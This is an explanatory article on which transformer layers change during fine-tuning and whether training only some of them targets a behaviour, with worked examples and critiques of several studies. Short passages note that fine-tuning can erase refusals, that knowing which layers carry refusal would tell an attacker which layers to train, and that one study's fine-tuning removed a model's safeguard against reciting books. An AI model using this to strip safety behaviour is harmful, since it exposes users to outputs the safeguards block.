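# Which layers change during fine-tuning, and whether training only some of them targets a behaviour

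## What changes in a model during fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is the continued training of a neural network on new data, after a much larger first round of training called pre-training. Developers use it to turn a general language model into one that follows instructions, writes summaries or refuses dangerous requests. The network is a stack of layers, and fine-tuning seldom changes all of them equally. People therefore ask which layers change, and whether training only a few of them can alter one behaviour without affecting the rest. Both questions are harder than they look because "change" has several senses, and a layer may change a lot in one sense but hardly at all in another.

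### Layers and the running state

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through its layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each position separately.

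Neither part replaces the vector that comes in. Each computes something from it and adds the result. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of language models, writes the two steps for layer l as follows:

x_mid = x_l + attention(x_l)

x_(l+1) = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Researchers call the running state x the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the state into a probability for every possible next token. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) notes a variation in the Pythia and CodeGen models, where attention and MLP start from the same state and the layer sums their outputs.

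The state after layer 20 is the original token vector plus everything that layers 1 to 20 have added to it, so a measurement of that state is never a measurement of layer 20 alone.

### From loss to weight update

Training needs a single number for how wrong the model is. This number is the loss. For fine-tuning on pairs of an instruction and a response, Li, Li and Zhou (2024), in *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, give the usual form:

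L = −(1/n) · Σ log p(token j | instruction, response tokens before j)

The sum runs over the n tokens of the response. A correct token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. Lowering the loss means raising the probability of the responses in the training data.

The gradient contains one slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. The gradient for a weight matrix is a matrix of the same size, so each layer has its own gradient. The gradient norm is a single number for that gradient's size, usually the square root of the sum of the squared slopes.

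Backpropagation computes a gradient for every layer. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described it for simple layered networks, and the same principle applies to transformers. A forward pass computes the output from the bottom layer to the top. A backward pass then starts from the gradient of the error with respect to the output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time, down to the first. The gradient for a weight is the backward signal at the unit it leads to, multiplied by the activity of the unit it comes from. A layer's gradient therefore depends both on the layers below it, which supply its input, and on the layers above it, which rescale the signal on its way down.

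The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. In plain gradient descent, the simplest version that Rumelhart and colleagues give, each weight moves against its slope, in proportion to a constant η, the learning rate:

Δw = −η · ∂L/∂w

Training runs for language models more often use Adam or a variant of it. The rule that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed is

Δw = −α · m / (√v + ε)

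where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Both averages start at zero, and Adam corrects them for that.) The division largely cancels the scale of the gradient, so under Adam a layer with large gradients need not receive large updates.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and freezing

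Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Layer-restricted training changes only chosen layers and freezes the others, so their weights stay the same. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) includes a simple example among its comparisons, a GPT-2 model in which only the last two layers are trained.

Their own method, low-rank adaptation, takes another route to the same economy. It freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and adds a product of two thin matrices, B and A, next to it, so that an input x gives

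h = W₀x + BAx

Training changes only A and B. The inner dimension of their product BA, the rank r, can be very small. A square matrix in GPT-3 with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while A and B together have about 98,000 at r = 4. BA is the weight update ΔW, and after training one can add it to W₀ and run the model as before. Hu and colleagues start B at zero so that the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. By the chain rule, the gradient for A is then exactly zero at the first step in every layer, whatever the layer does. Comparisons of gradients across layers in a LoRA run have to account for such artefacts.

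Using LoRA and choosing which layers to train are separate decisions. One can add LoRA matrices to every layer or to only three. Hu and colleagues added them only to the attention modules and froze the MLPs.

A frozen layer's weights don't change, but the gradient still passes through them to earlier layers. In PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, a programmer freezes a weight by switching off a setting called requires_grad. An answer in *Backpropagation with requires_grad=False*, a thread on the library's forum, explains that the software then stores no gradient for that weight but still passes the signal back through it, as far as the earliest weight that needs a gradient. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) relied on this in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. They placed an untrained image encoder in front of a frozen language model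 of 7 billion parameters and trained the encoder on captioned images, so every gradient that reached the encoder had passed through the frozen layers.

A frozen layer's output can change during fine-tuning even though its weights do not. If an earlier layer has been trained, the frozen layer applies the same function to a different input, and what it adds to that input will generally differ.

### Four quantities that are easy to run together

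"This layer changed a lot" can refer to any of the following.

- **The gradient at the layer** is a slope at one moment of training. It exists even if no training follows: Li and colleagues computed gradients for ten language models without fine-tuning any of them.
- **The weight update**, ΔW, is the difference between the layer's weights after and before training. Divided by the size of the original weights, it becomes the relative update.
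- **The representational change** is the difference in the layer's activations on a fixed set of inputs before and after training. Billa, for instance, runs 290 inputs through a model both times and compares the states at seven depths.
- **The effect of the update on behaviour** is what the layer's new weights do to the model's output. One way to find it is to put the new weights into that layer alone, keep the old weights everywhere else, and look at what comes out.

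A network small enough to calculate by hand shows how much these can differ. Its state is a single number, and each of its three layers has one weight. Layers 1 and 3 multiply the current state by their weight and add the result to the state. Layer 2 does the same when the state is positive and otherwise adds nothing. The weights are 1, −0.5 and 3. For an input of 1, the state goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, and then to 4, which is the output. Suppose the training target is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, which here is 0.5.

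The backward pass starts with the slope of the loss with respect to the output, which is 4 − 5 = −1. The weight of layer 3 multiplied a state of 1, so its gradient is −1 × 1 = −1. Going back through layer 3 multiplies the slope by 4 (1 for the state that carries over, 3 for the weight), which makes it −4. The weight of layer 2 multiplied a state of 2, so its gradient is −4 × 2 = −8. Going back through layer 2 halves the slope to −2. The weight of layer 1 multiplied an input of 1, so its gradient is also −2. The table below shows the result of one step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. Its last two columns show what each layer's update does on its own.

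| Layer | Gradient | Weight update | Relative update | Change in state after the layer, all three updated | Change in output for input 1, this update alone | Change in output for input −1, this update alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | +0.02 | 2% | +0.02 | +0.04 | −0.08 |
| 2 | −8 | +0.08 | 16% | +0.17 | +0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | +0.01 | 0.3% | +0.70 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

With all three updates, the output for input 1 rises from 4 to about 4.70. The largest representational change is at layer 3, which has the smallest gradient and the smallest update. Nearly all of that change arises because layer 2 moved the state and layer 3 multiplied the difference by four. Even as a share of the original state, the change after layer 3 (17%) is as large as the change after layer 2. Someone who compared only activations would wrongly conclude that training had acted on the last layer at least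 as much as on the middle one.

Gradient size predicts effect for the trained input because, for a small enough step of gradient descent, the change in loss from one layer's update is proportional to the square of that layer's gradient. The prediction fails for the other input, −1. The state that reaches layer 2 is then negative, so the layer adds nothing and its update, the largest of the three, has no effect. If layer 2 did not have its cut-off at zero, its gradient on the training example would still be −8, but its update would change the output for −1 by −0.64. Since the gradient on the training data is the same with or without the cut-off, it can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

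If layers 2 and 3 are frozen in the same example, layer 1's gradient is still −2, because the signal passes through them as before. After the step, layer 2 adds −1.01 to the state instead of −1, and layer 3 adds 3.03 instead of 3, although neither layer's weight has changed.

### What counts as a targeted behaviour

The two inputs of the toy network stand for two aims of fine-tuning, a change in one place and no change elsewhere. Research on knowledge editing, which alters single facts in a language model, measures both. *MetaKE* (2026), a paper on one editing method, defines efficacy as the share of edited prompts on which the model's top answer is the new target, and specificity as the share of unrelated prompts on which the top answer is the same as before the edit. It also reports generalisation, the success rate on rewordings of the edited prompt. It makes sense to count this as part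 of efficacy, because an edit should hold for more than one wording.

Making an edit take effect is often easier than keeping it from affecting other answers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), fine-tuning the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on altered facts reached 100% efficacy, but the model then gave wrong answers to nearly 90% of the neighbouring prompts, which the edit should not have affected. Reporting only the efficacy figure would make the edit look completely successful.

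The third test is persistence, meaning the change should survive further training. A model that refuses a certain kind of request may stop refusing after a customer fine-tunes it on unrelated data. The editing measures above do not cover this, because they test the model right after the edit. In the strict sense, a behaviour is targeted if the change passes all three tests. Layer-restricted training targets a behaviour only if it does better on these tests than training every layer.

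### Why it matters which layers change

The most immediate reason to train only some of the weights is to save memory and computation. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight that trains, and a frozen weight needs neither. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues report that LoRA cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. They also report that, at rank 4 on two of the attention matrices, it cut the file for each adapted model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The computation saved depends on which layers are frozen. If only the top layers train, the backward pass can stop early, but training the first layer alone still requires a backward pass through the whole stack.

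Another reason is forgetting, the loss of older abilities as new training overwrites them. If the damage came mostly from changes to certain layers, freezing those layers might prevent it. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues offer some evidence that freezing can help. Their system, trained only on captions, answered 29.5% of questions about images correctly with the language model frozen and 24.0% with it fine-tuned. With four worked examples in the prompt, it answered 38.2% and 29.2% correctly. They attribute the gap to the small amount of captioned data compared with the text used in pre-training. Because they froze the whole language model, their comparison can't show which layers needed protection.

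Billa lists some common ways practitioners treat layers differently by depth: freezing the lower layers, placing LoRA matrices late in the network, and giving different layers different learning rates. All three rely on the assumption that some layers change more than others, in a pattern regular enough to exploit.

The other reasons to study which layers change are understanding and safety. Elhage and colleagues observe that developers and users still find unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour in large models years after training, and they hope that understanding the models' internal computations will help to explain and predict it. Fine-tuning can add or remove such behaviour. If the refusal of dangerous requests depended on a few layers, a developer could freeze those layers before a customer fine-tuned the model, or inspect them afterwards, but an attacker with access to the weights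 would also know which layers to train to remove the refusals.

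## What do gradients show, layer by layer?

Gradients take the least compute to collect of any evidence on where fine-tuning would act, because they need only one forward and one backward pass per training example. Li and colleagues computed them for five pre-trained language models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and for the instruction-tuned version of each. They tested whether the gradients differ, layer by layer, between training text that contains only an answer and text that also contains the reasoning behind it.

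They drew 500 examples at random for each task. One task was AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, which they used in three versions. In a typical problem, a train 600 metres long passes a signal post in 40 seconds, and the solver must find how long it takes to cross a 3-kilometre bridge. In the answer-only version, the whole response is "(A)". The short version adds two lines of arithmetic before the answer. GPT-4o wrote the detailed version, which explains four steps in full sentences. The responses average 3, 60 and 547 tokens respectively.

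### One number per layer

The study covers only the attention part of each layer, which has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens a position draws information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it receives. Li and colleagues reduce the gradient G of each matrix to one number. They start from the singular value decomposition,

G = U Σ Vᵀ

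which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The stretch factors σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values. Their sum is the nuclear norm:

‖G‖* = σ₁ + σ₂ + …

The usual gradient norm for a matrix is the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), where σ₁, σ₂, … are the gradient's singular values. The nuclear norm is the sum of those values. If a gradient has a single nonzero singular value of 5, both norms are 5. If it has two, 4 and 3, the Frobenius norm is still 5 but the nuclear norm is 7. The nuclear norm therefore grows with both the size of a gradient and the number of directions it is spread over.

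With one nuclear norm per layer, each type of matrix has a curve s₁, s₂, …, s_N that runs from the first layer to the last. To express how uneven a curve is, Li and colleagues take the mean absolute difference (MAD) between neighbouring layers:

MAD = 1/(N − 1) · Σ |s_(i+1) − s_i|

The sum runs over the N − 1 pairs of neighbours. For the value matrices of Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of the ten models, the AQuA responses gave these differences:

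| Response | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 37.29 | 16.12 | 3.94 | 17.32 |
| Short reasoning | 5.08 | 2.14 | 0.86 | 2.36 |
| Detailed reasoning | 1.15 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training on answers alone produces larger gradients in the early layers and sharp differences between layers, while training on detailed reasoning makes the gradients similar throughout the model. They regard this similarity as a sign of more stable training.

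The early-layer pattern doesn't hold for all four matrices. The output matrices behave like the value matrices, but the key matrices do not. With bare answers, the key matrices' differences average 7.20 in the early layers and 8.40 in the last ones, and on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, they are again highest in the last layers.

The overall figures also reflect the size of the gradients, not just how much they differ between layers, because the MAD is in the same units as the gradient norms. A curve with the values 10, 4, 4, 4 has a MAD of 2. Dividing every value by ten lowers the MAD to 0.2, although the first layer still has two and a half times the gradient of the others. Some of the drop from 17.32 to 0.64 must therefore come from smaller gradients everywhere. Taking the ratio of the early figure to the last one roughly removes the overall scale. For the value matrices, this ratio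 falls from 9.5 with bare answers to 3.5 with detailed reasoning, so the differences do become more even along the depth of the model. For the key matrices, it falls from 0.86 to 0.52, so the last layers stand out more than before.

### Wrong answers and shuffled reasoning

If gradients reflect how well a response fits what the model has already learned, wrong responses should produce larger gradients. Li and colleagues tested this by pairing every question with a wrong answer. For the versions with reasoning, they shuffled the responses' sentences across the whole dataset, so each sentence remained intact but no longer followed from the one before.

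On AQuA, shuffling the responses changed the gradient norms by less than 1% when the responses were bare answers. When they included detailed reasoning, shuffling raised the norms of the value matrices by an average of 81% on AQuA and 47% on ECQA. On both datasets, the five layers with the largest gaps between correct and shuffled responses were all among the first eight. Instruction-tuned models were no better than their pre-trained versions at distinguishing the two.

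Li and colleagues infer that the models can't connect a question with its answer unless the reasoning is spelled out. They may be right, but a model that guesses would produce the same result, because it gives the right letter the same probability as a wrong one. The gradient may also have little to do with the choice of letter, since a pre-trained model first has to learn to respond with a letter in brackets.

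The result for detailed reasoning also does not show that a model recognises false reasoning. Shuffled sentences jump from one problem to another, which makes them hard to predict even when every sentence is true. A better test would keep the text coherent and introduce a single error, such as a wrong multiplication that the later steps carry forward.

### How much of the effect is length?

The three versions of AQuA differ in length as much as in reasoning. Length affects the gradient because the loss is an average over the response's tokens, so each token counts for less in a longer response. If the model guesses among five letters and gives the right one a probability of 0.2, that token has a loss of 1.61. It adds 0.54 to the average loss of a three-token response but only 0.003 to that of a 547-token response. The other tokens in the long response are largely connecting words, repeated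 numbers and simple sums, which the model can mostly predict from the preceding text.

Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the smaller gradients. They suggest that each step in detailed reasoning follows closely from the last, so the model gives each token a higher probability and the losses are lower. This would explain smaller gradients in general, but not why particular layers should differ.

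To rule out length as the cause, they computed gradients for Wikipedia passages cut to about 100, 500 and 1,000 tokens. They report that passage length doesn't affect the size or fluctuation of the gradients, and conclude that the reasoning must be responsible. The results in their appendix don't fully support this. The next table sorts results for the value matrices of Qwen2-1.5B by response length. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and "popular" and "unpopular" refer to how many views a Wikipedia article had in 2021.

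| Training text | Average tokens | MAD over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA, answer only | 3 | 17.32 |
| AQuA, short reasoning | 60 | 2.36 |
| Unpopular Wikipedia articles | 98 | 2.41 |
| GSM8K, short reasoning | 101 | 0.99 |
| Popular Wikipedia articles | 119 | 1.63 |
| Popular Wikipedia articles | 499 | 1.08 |
| AQuA, detailed reasoning, shuffled | 530 | 1.35 |
| AQuA, detailed reasoning | 547 | 0.64 |
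| Popular Wikipedia articles | 976 | 0.84 |

For the popular articles, the figure halves as the passages become eight times longer. It falls more on AQuA, by a factor of 3.7, between short responses and detailed ones nine times as long. This suggests that something besides length separates short from detailed reasoning. The passage test is much less informative about bare answers, because the shortest popular passage is forty times as long as the three-token answer.

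Texts of similar length still differ, so content matters too. The figures range from 0.99 to 2.41 at around 100 tokens and from 0.64 to 1.35 at around 500. These gaps are at most 2.4-fold, compared with 27-fold between bare and detailed answers on AQuA. Most of the headline effect therefore appears only in a comparison that doesn't control for length.

Length alone doesn't explain everything either. On Sensemaking, where the model picks the sentence that goes against common sense, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B has a value-matrix MAD of 5.14 for answers of 3 tokens and 5.28 for short explanations of 22 tokens, so neither the sevenfold increase in length nor the explanation reduced it. It fell to 0.87 only with the detailed version, at 450 tokens. A cleaner experiment would compute the gradient of the final answer tokens alone, with and without the reasoning in front of them.

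All these figures describe the models at their starting weights. A model that has never been trained on the answer format may learn it within a few steps, and the large gradients in the early layers could then shrink quickly. The figures can't show how long those gradients would stay large, or whether the early layers would end up changing more than the others.

### Size and spread of the gradient

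In *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, the same group (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) then asked whether good and bad training data produce different gradients, using nine models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They scored instruction data with four automatic measures of quality, including a difficulty rating by GPT-4o, and computed gradients for the 200 highest-scoring and 200 lowest-scoring examples. They also compared two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and s1.1, a set of 1,000 much harder problems. Both had long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

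Besides the nuclear norm they report the effective rank, which measures how many directions a gradient is spread over, whatever its size. Each singular value is first turned into a share of the total, p_j = σ_j / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), and then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j)

A gradient with ten equal singular values has an effective rank of 10, and one with only one nonzero singular value has an effective rank of 1. The values 4 and 3 from the earlier example give 1.98, which is close to 2 because they are almost equal. WizardLM and Magpie are collections of instructions and responses that language models generated. The results for the value matrices of Qwen2.5-7B follow.

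| Data | Nuclear norm, harder set | Nuclear norm, easier set | Effective rank, harder set | Effective rank, easier set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM | 3.1 | 6.8 | 114.9 | 19.1 |
| Magpie | 3.0 | 3.1 | 118.0 | 102.7 |
| Worked mathematics (s1.1 and GSM8K) | 1.9 | 2.4 | 170.4 | 126.7 |

In Magpie, whose examples are all fairly clean, the nuclear norm hardly separates the harder half from the easier half, but the effective rank still does. Li and colleagues therefore treat a high effective rank as the better sign of good data. They didn't test whether selecting data by effective rank improves a trained model.

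Response length may also contribute to the difference in effective rank. The gradient of a weight matrix for one example is a sum with one term per token position, and each term has rank 1, so the total rank can't exceed the number of positions. Long solutions can therefore reach a higher effective rank than very short responses can. Without a comparison at equal length, it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from quality.

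The follow-up also measured the cosine similarity between gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The reported similarities between matrices of the same layer, and between neighbouring layers, were all within about 0.002 of zero. This is weak evidence that the layers learn unrelated things, because two random vectors in spaces with so many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The entries of query matrices in different layers also have no natural correspondence, so even layers that worked closely together could have a similarity near zero.

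Within one model, the layer-by-layer gradient curves kept almost the same shape whatever the data. The shape was also broadly similar from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, with a peak in the middle layers when the data came from GSM8K. It differed considerably between model families, as the 2024 study had found with older models. In that study, Gemma 2 curves typically had two peaks, Qwen2 curves had one, and Llama 3 curves had no obvious peak.

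### Does the ranking of layers stay the same?

Anyone who wants to choose layers by their gradients needs to know whether the ranking of layers is a fixed property of the network or changes with the task or during training. If it changes, they have to measure the gradients again.

Quélennec, Hezbri and colleagues (2025), in *Study of Training Dynamics for Memory-Constrained Fine-Tuning*, take the first view. They propose that the ranking depends mainly on the architecture and stays largely the same across tasks and over the course of training. Their aim is to fine-tune networks on small devices, and their main tests use three compact image classifiers. A "layer" in their work is a single convolution, an operation that slides a small filter over an image, and it has several input channels. For each channel they take the Euclidean norm of the gradient and divide it by the memory that training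 the channel would need. They then add up the channels:

layer score = Σ ‖gradient of channel c‖ / (weight memory of c + activation memory of c)

They fine-tuned each network on seven image datasets, with three random seeds per dataset. For each of the 21 runs, they summed each layer's score over all epochs (passes through the data) and ranked the layers by the total. They then compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For MobileNetV2, every pair of runs had a correlation of at least 0.8.

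This is good evidence that the ranking carries over from one image task to another. It is much weaker evidence that the ranking stays the same during training, because a sum over all epochs hides any change between the first and the last. Quélennec and colleagues say that a few epochs are enough for a reliable ranking, which suggests that the order does not change greatly later on.

Dividing each layer's gradient norm by its memory use also helps produce the agreement. Each layer uses the same amount of memory for every dataset, and in MobileNetV2 that amount varies so widely between layers that Quélennec and colleagues plot it on a logarithmic scale. Two runs with different gradients can therefore rank the layers alike, since both divide by the same widely varying numbers. Quélennec and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is stronger with the memory-adjusted score than with the plain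 norm.

Their theoretical argument starts from how these networks are originally trained. Weight decay tends to keep the weights small, and batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from a batch of examples, keeps the activations within bounds. Fine-tuning on a similar task changes neither much, so the relative sizes of the gradients should carry over. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't settle which layers have the largest gradients. In their derivation for a simple block with a skip connection, a path that carries the block's input directly to its output, gradient norms rise or stay level from the first layer of the block to the last. Elsewhere they state that the first layer usually has a much higher gradient norm than the ones after it.

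The stability doesn't hold for individual channels within a layer. Quélennec and colleagues found that the distributions of channel gradient norms differed clearly between every pair of datasets. Their training method, TraDy, therefore fixes the set of layers in advance but draws new channels at random after every epoch.

*Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction* (Liu and Litman, 2025) starts from the opposite assumption. The task is to classify why a writer revised a sentence, for example to make it clearer or to add relevant evidence. Liu and Litman fine-tuned Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on two fairly small collections of revisions, one from essays by pupils in grades four to eight. Their method, IR-Tuning, scores each transformer layer by its gradient norm, with no adjustment for memory, then trains the high-scoring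 layers with LoRA and freezes the rest. By default, it repeats the selection at every training step.

The number of layers to train isn't fixed either. IR-Tuning sorts the scores and splits them where the sum of the two groups' variances is smallest. Suppose five layers have scores of 9, 8, 3, 2 and 1. Splitting after the 8 gives variances of 0.25 and 0.67, a sum of 0.92. Splitting one place earlier gives a sum of 7.25, and one place later gives 7.14. The method would train the two highest-scoring layers and freeze the other three until the next step gives new scores.

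In their plots for the pupils' essays, Liu and Litman show that scores differ between layers, and that some layers' scores vary a great deal during training while others hardly move. They interpret strong variation as a sign that a layer is actively learning, and weak variation as a sign that it was frozen for most of the run. But IR-Tuning itself selects which layers may learn at each step, so the plots reflect this selection as well as any tendency the model would have shown without it. Batches of 16 examples add noise, because different examples give different gradients even if the weights stay the same.

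The two studies measured such different things that their claims hardly collide:

- **Architecture.** MobileNetV2 mixes types of convolution that differ greatly in size and cost, and some types rank high again and again. In the Llama and Mistral models every layer has the same design and the same dimensions. A ranking of their layers can't rest on differences of that kind.
- **Normalisation of the score.** Dividing by memory can reorder the layers of an image network. In a transformer whose layers all need the same memory, it would leave the order exactly as it was.
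- **Normalisation inside the network.** The argument for stability relies partly on batch normalisation. Llama and Mistral models instead rescale each token's vector separately, so the argument doesn't carry over without further work.
- **Time.** Quélennec and colleagues summed the scores over at least 50 epochs, whereas Liu and Litman act on the score at a single step. An order can be steady on average and still fluctuate from step to step.
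- **Training.** The image networks learned by plain gradient descent. IR-Tuning uses Adam and LoRA, and changes the set of trainable layers as it goes.

Even the claim that rankings vary by model fits the first view, because a ranking that depends on architecture should differ between architectures. The disagreement is about change during training, which neither study isolates.

For language models, the best evidence of stability across tasks comes from Li and colleagues' follow-up, where they observed that one model's gradient curves keep their shape on different data. They judged this from plots, at the starting weights, and only for the attention matrices. Their earlier figures for Qwen2-1.5B show some limits to this stability, because the balance between early and last layers shifted considerably when detailed reasoning replaced bare answers. Quélennec and colleagues' report that transformers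 show patterns similar to those of their image networks also supports stability across tasks.

A ranking from one task should therefore be roughly right for another task on the same model, provided the responses have a similar length and form. There is little reason to expect it to hold for a different family of models. It is not yet known whether the ranking lasts through a fine-tuning run, and methods such as GRASS re-measure gradients during training in case it changes. The missing experiment is fairly simple. One would fine-tune all layers of a transformer, compute the plain gradient norms at regular intervals on the same large set of examples, and correlate the rankings. Using the same large set each time would keep small-batch noise out of the comparison, and training every layer would remove the effect of choosing which layers to train.

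## Where do the weights actually move?

Comparing each layer's weights before and after fine-tuning shows where training changed the model. The pattern can be quite different from that of the gradients at the starting weights, which show only where training would act first.

### Uneven gradients, even updates

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, plotted the gradients and the weight changes for the same edits. They used BART, a transformer with an encoder that reads a question and a decoder that writes the answer. Each edit changed a single answer, such as the capital of Namibia from "Namibia" to "Windhoek". The large gradients were mostly in the first encoder layer and the last decoder layer, but fine-tuning changed all layers almost equally.

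They attribute this to the optimiser, RMSProp, which like Adam divides each weight's gradient g by the root of a running average of g². At the first step that average is only (1 − ρ) · g², where ρ is a constant just below 1. The size of the gradient then cancels completely, and only its sign and the learning rate η set the step:

Δw = −(sign of g) · η / √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.99, a weight with a gradient of 100 and a weight with a gradient of 0.01 both move by ten times the learning rate on the first step. Most edits needed only one step, so the layers had little time to move by different amounts.

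Over a longer run, layers' total updates can diverge, because with optimisers of this kind they depend heavily on how consistent each layer's gradients are from batch to batch, not simply on how large those gradients are. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign for 100 steps moves about 100 step lengths. If the sign flips at random, the weight typically ends up only about 10 step lengths from its start. A gradient norm taken at one moment doesn't measure this consistency.

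The gradients were still somewhat useful for choosing a layer. When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned one layer at a time, the first layer gave the best results. On question answering, training only that layer made 98.7% of the edits succeed and preserved 91.4% of the model's other answers. Training all layers made 100% of the edits succeed but preserved only 67.6% of the other answers. On a fact-checking task with BERT, another transformer, the first layer again did best on these two measures, but only 42% of the edits carried over to rewordings, compared with 96% when all layers were trained.

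The same study also trained a second network, KnowledgeEditor, to turn a gradient into an update that makes the edit while preserving other answers. With it, 94.7% of the question-answering edits succeeded and 98.7% of the other answers were preserved. Its updates were concentrated in a few components, mainly the query and key matrices, which did not have the largest gradients. For the same edit, the gradient, the fine-tuning update and the KnowledgeEditor update were each largest in different parts of the network.

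### The weight norms behind LISA

A popular method for choosing which layers to train began with a measurement of weights under LoRA. Pan, Liu and colleagues, in *LISA*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B on 52,000 conversations that GPT-4 had generated. After every step they recorded the norm of each layer's weights θ, and then averaged over the T steps of the run:

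w(layer) = (1/T) · Σ ‖θ_t‖₂

With LoRA, the embedding (the token vectors at the bottom of the model) or the output head (the final matrix at the top) had the largest norm, often hundreds of times that of the layers in between. Full fine-tuning showed no such marked pattern. Pan and colleagues conclude that the two methods differ in how much importance they give each layer.

However, this quantity measures how large the weights are, not how much they changed. A weight that goes from 100 to 100.1 has an average of about 100, while one that goes from 1 to 2 has an average of 1.5, although it moved ten times as far. It is also unclear from the formula whether θ in a LoRA run means only the small trained matrices or the original weights with the update added. If it means only the trained matrices, their norms in the middle layers would be small partly because LoRA starts one matrix of each pair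 at zero. The measurement is therefore poor evidence that LoRA changes the first and last layers most.

The training method, LISA, tries to reproduce the pattern without LoRA's low-rank limit. In principle, each layer should train with a probability equal to its norm under LoRA divided by its norm under full fine-tuning, so that layers with small LoRA norms train less often. In practice, Pan and colleagues simplify this:

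1. The embedding and the output head always train.
2. All the middle layers are frozen except a few drawn at random, usually two.
3. After a set number of steps, a new draw replaces them.

The measured norms thus decide only that the two ends always train. All middle layers have the same chance.

LISA trains only some layers at a time and redraws them at random during the run, so longer runs tend to reach more layers. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 middle layers, and the reported settings give about 12 draws of two layers in a run of 122 steps. Each middle layer then has a 46% chance of never being drawn, so on average only about 17 of the 32 would change.

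The next table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions with scores from 1 to 10.

| What trains | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 3.29 |
| LoRA matrices, rank 128 | 4.45 |
| Embedding and output head only | 4.63 |
| Both ends and a fixed random choice of middle layers | 4.60 to 4.67 |
| Both ends and two middle layers, redrawn during training (LISA) | 4.94 |
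| Everything | 4.75 |

Training a fixed set of middle layers along with the two ends did no better than training the ends alone. Rotating which middle layers were trained improved the score by about 0.3, and two further runs with different random draws scored 4.92 and 4.89. The rotation seems to be what helps, so LISA's success is not evidence for permanently freezing most of a model. The differences are fairly small, though, given a reported uncertainty of about 0.15 for most of these scores and 0.35 for training the ends alone. None of these runs froze the ends, so they can't show whether always training them helps.

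LISA's peak memory use for this model was 23 gigabytes, the same as LoRA's, compared with 59 gigabytes for full fine-tuning. With LLaMA-2-70B, LISA scored higher than full fine-tuning on MT-Bench (6.72 versus 6.25) but lower on GSM8K (61.1% versus 67.1%).

### Early layers in one study, late layers in another

Studies that measure weight updates disagree about where the largest ones are. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B Instruct significantly changed only a tiny fraction of its original weights, mostly in the lower layers. They trained the model with LoRA on 1,000 passages from 43 books, with instructions to continue each passage from memory, then reconstructed the weight update for all seven matrices in each of the 80 layers.

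The training did not make the model memorise these books. Ma and colleagues tested it on other books, and it improved only on those that the pre-trained version could already recite. For *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the similarity between the model's continuations and the real text rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The same fine-tuning barely improved the pre-trained version, which had no safeguards against reciting. The updates in the lower layers therefore coincided with the removal of a safeguard, not the storage of new text. We can't tell from their size alone whether they removed it, because smaller updates in higher layers may also have contributed.

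Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *CoCo-CoLa*, found the opposite pattern when they trained Llama models to answer factual questions in a given language. They used models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and the same set of questions in seven languages, with a separate fine-tuning run for each language. For each module in each layer, they averaged the absolute change over its n weights:

ΔW = (1/n) · Σ |W_before − W_after|

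The attention weights changed most in the last 6 of 16 layers in the smallest model, the last 14 of 28 in the middle one and the last 14 of 32 in the largest. In the two smaller models, the MLPs of these late layers also changed substantially for every language except English. Rahmati and colleagues take this as a sign that the MLP changes concern the choice of language, since the questions were the same in every run.

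The largest model complicates that interpretation, because its late MLPs changed just as much for English. Rahmati and colleagues suggest that it had more to learn about the task, as it answered only 12.9% of the English questions correctly before training. But a low starting score can't fully explain the change, because the smallest model started at 13.3% and its MLPs changed little for English.

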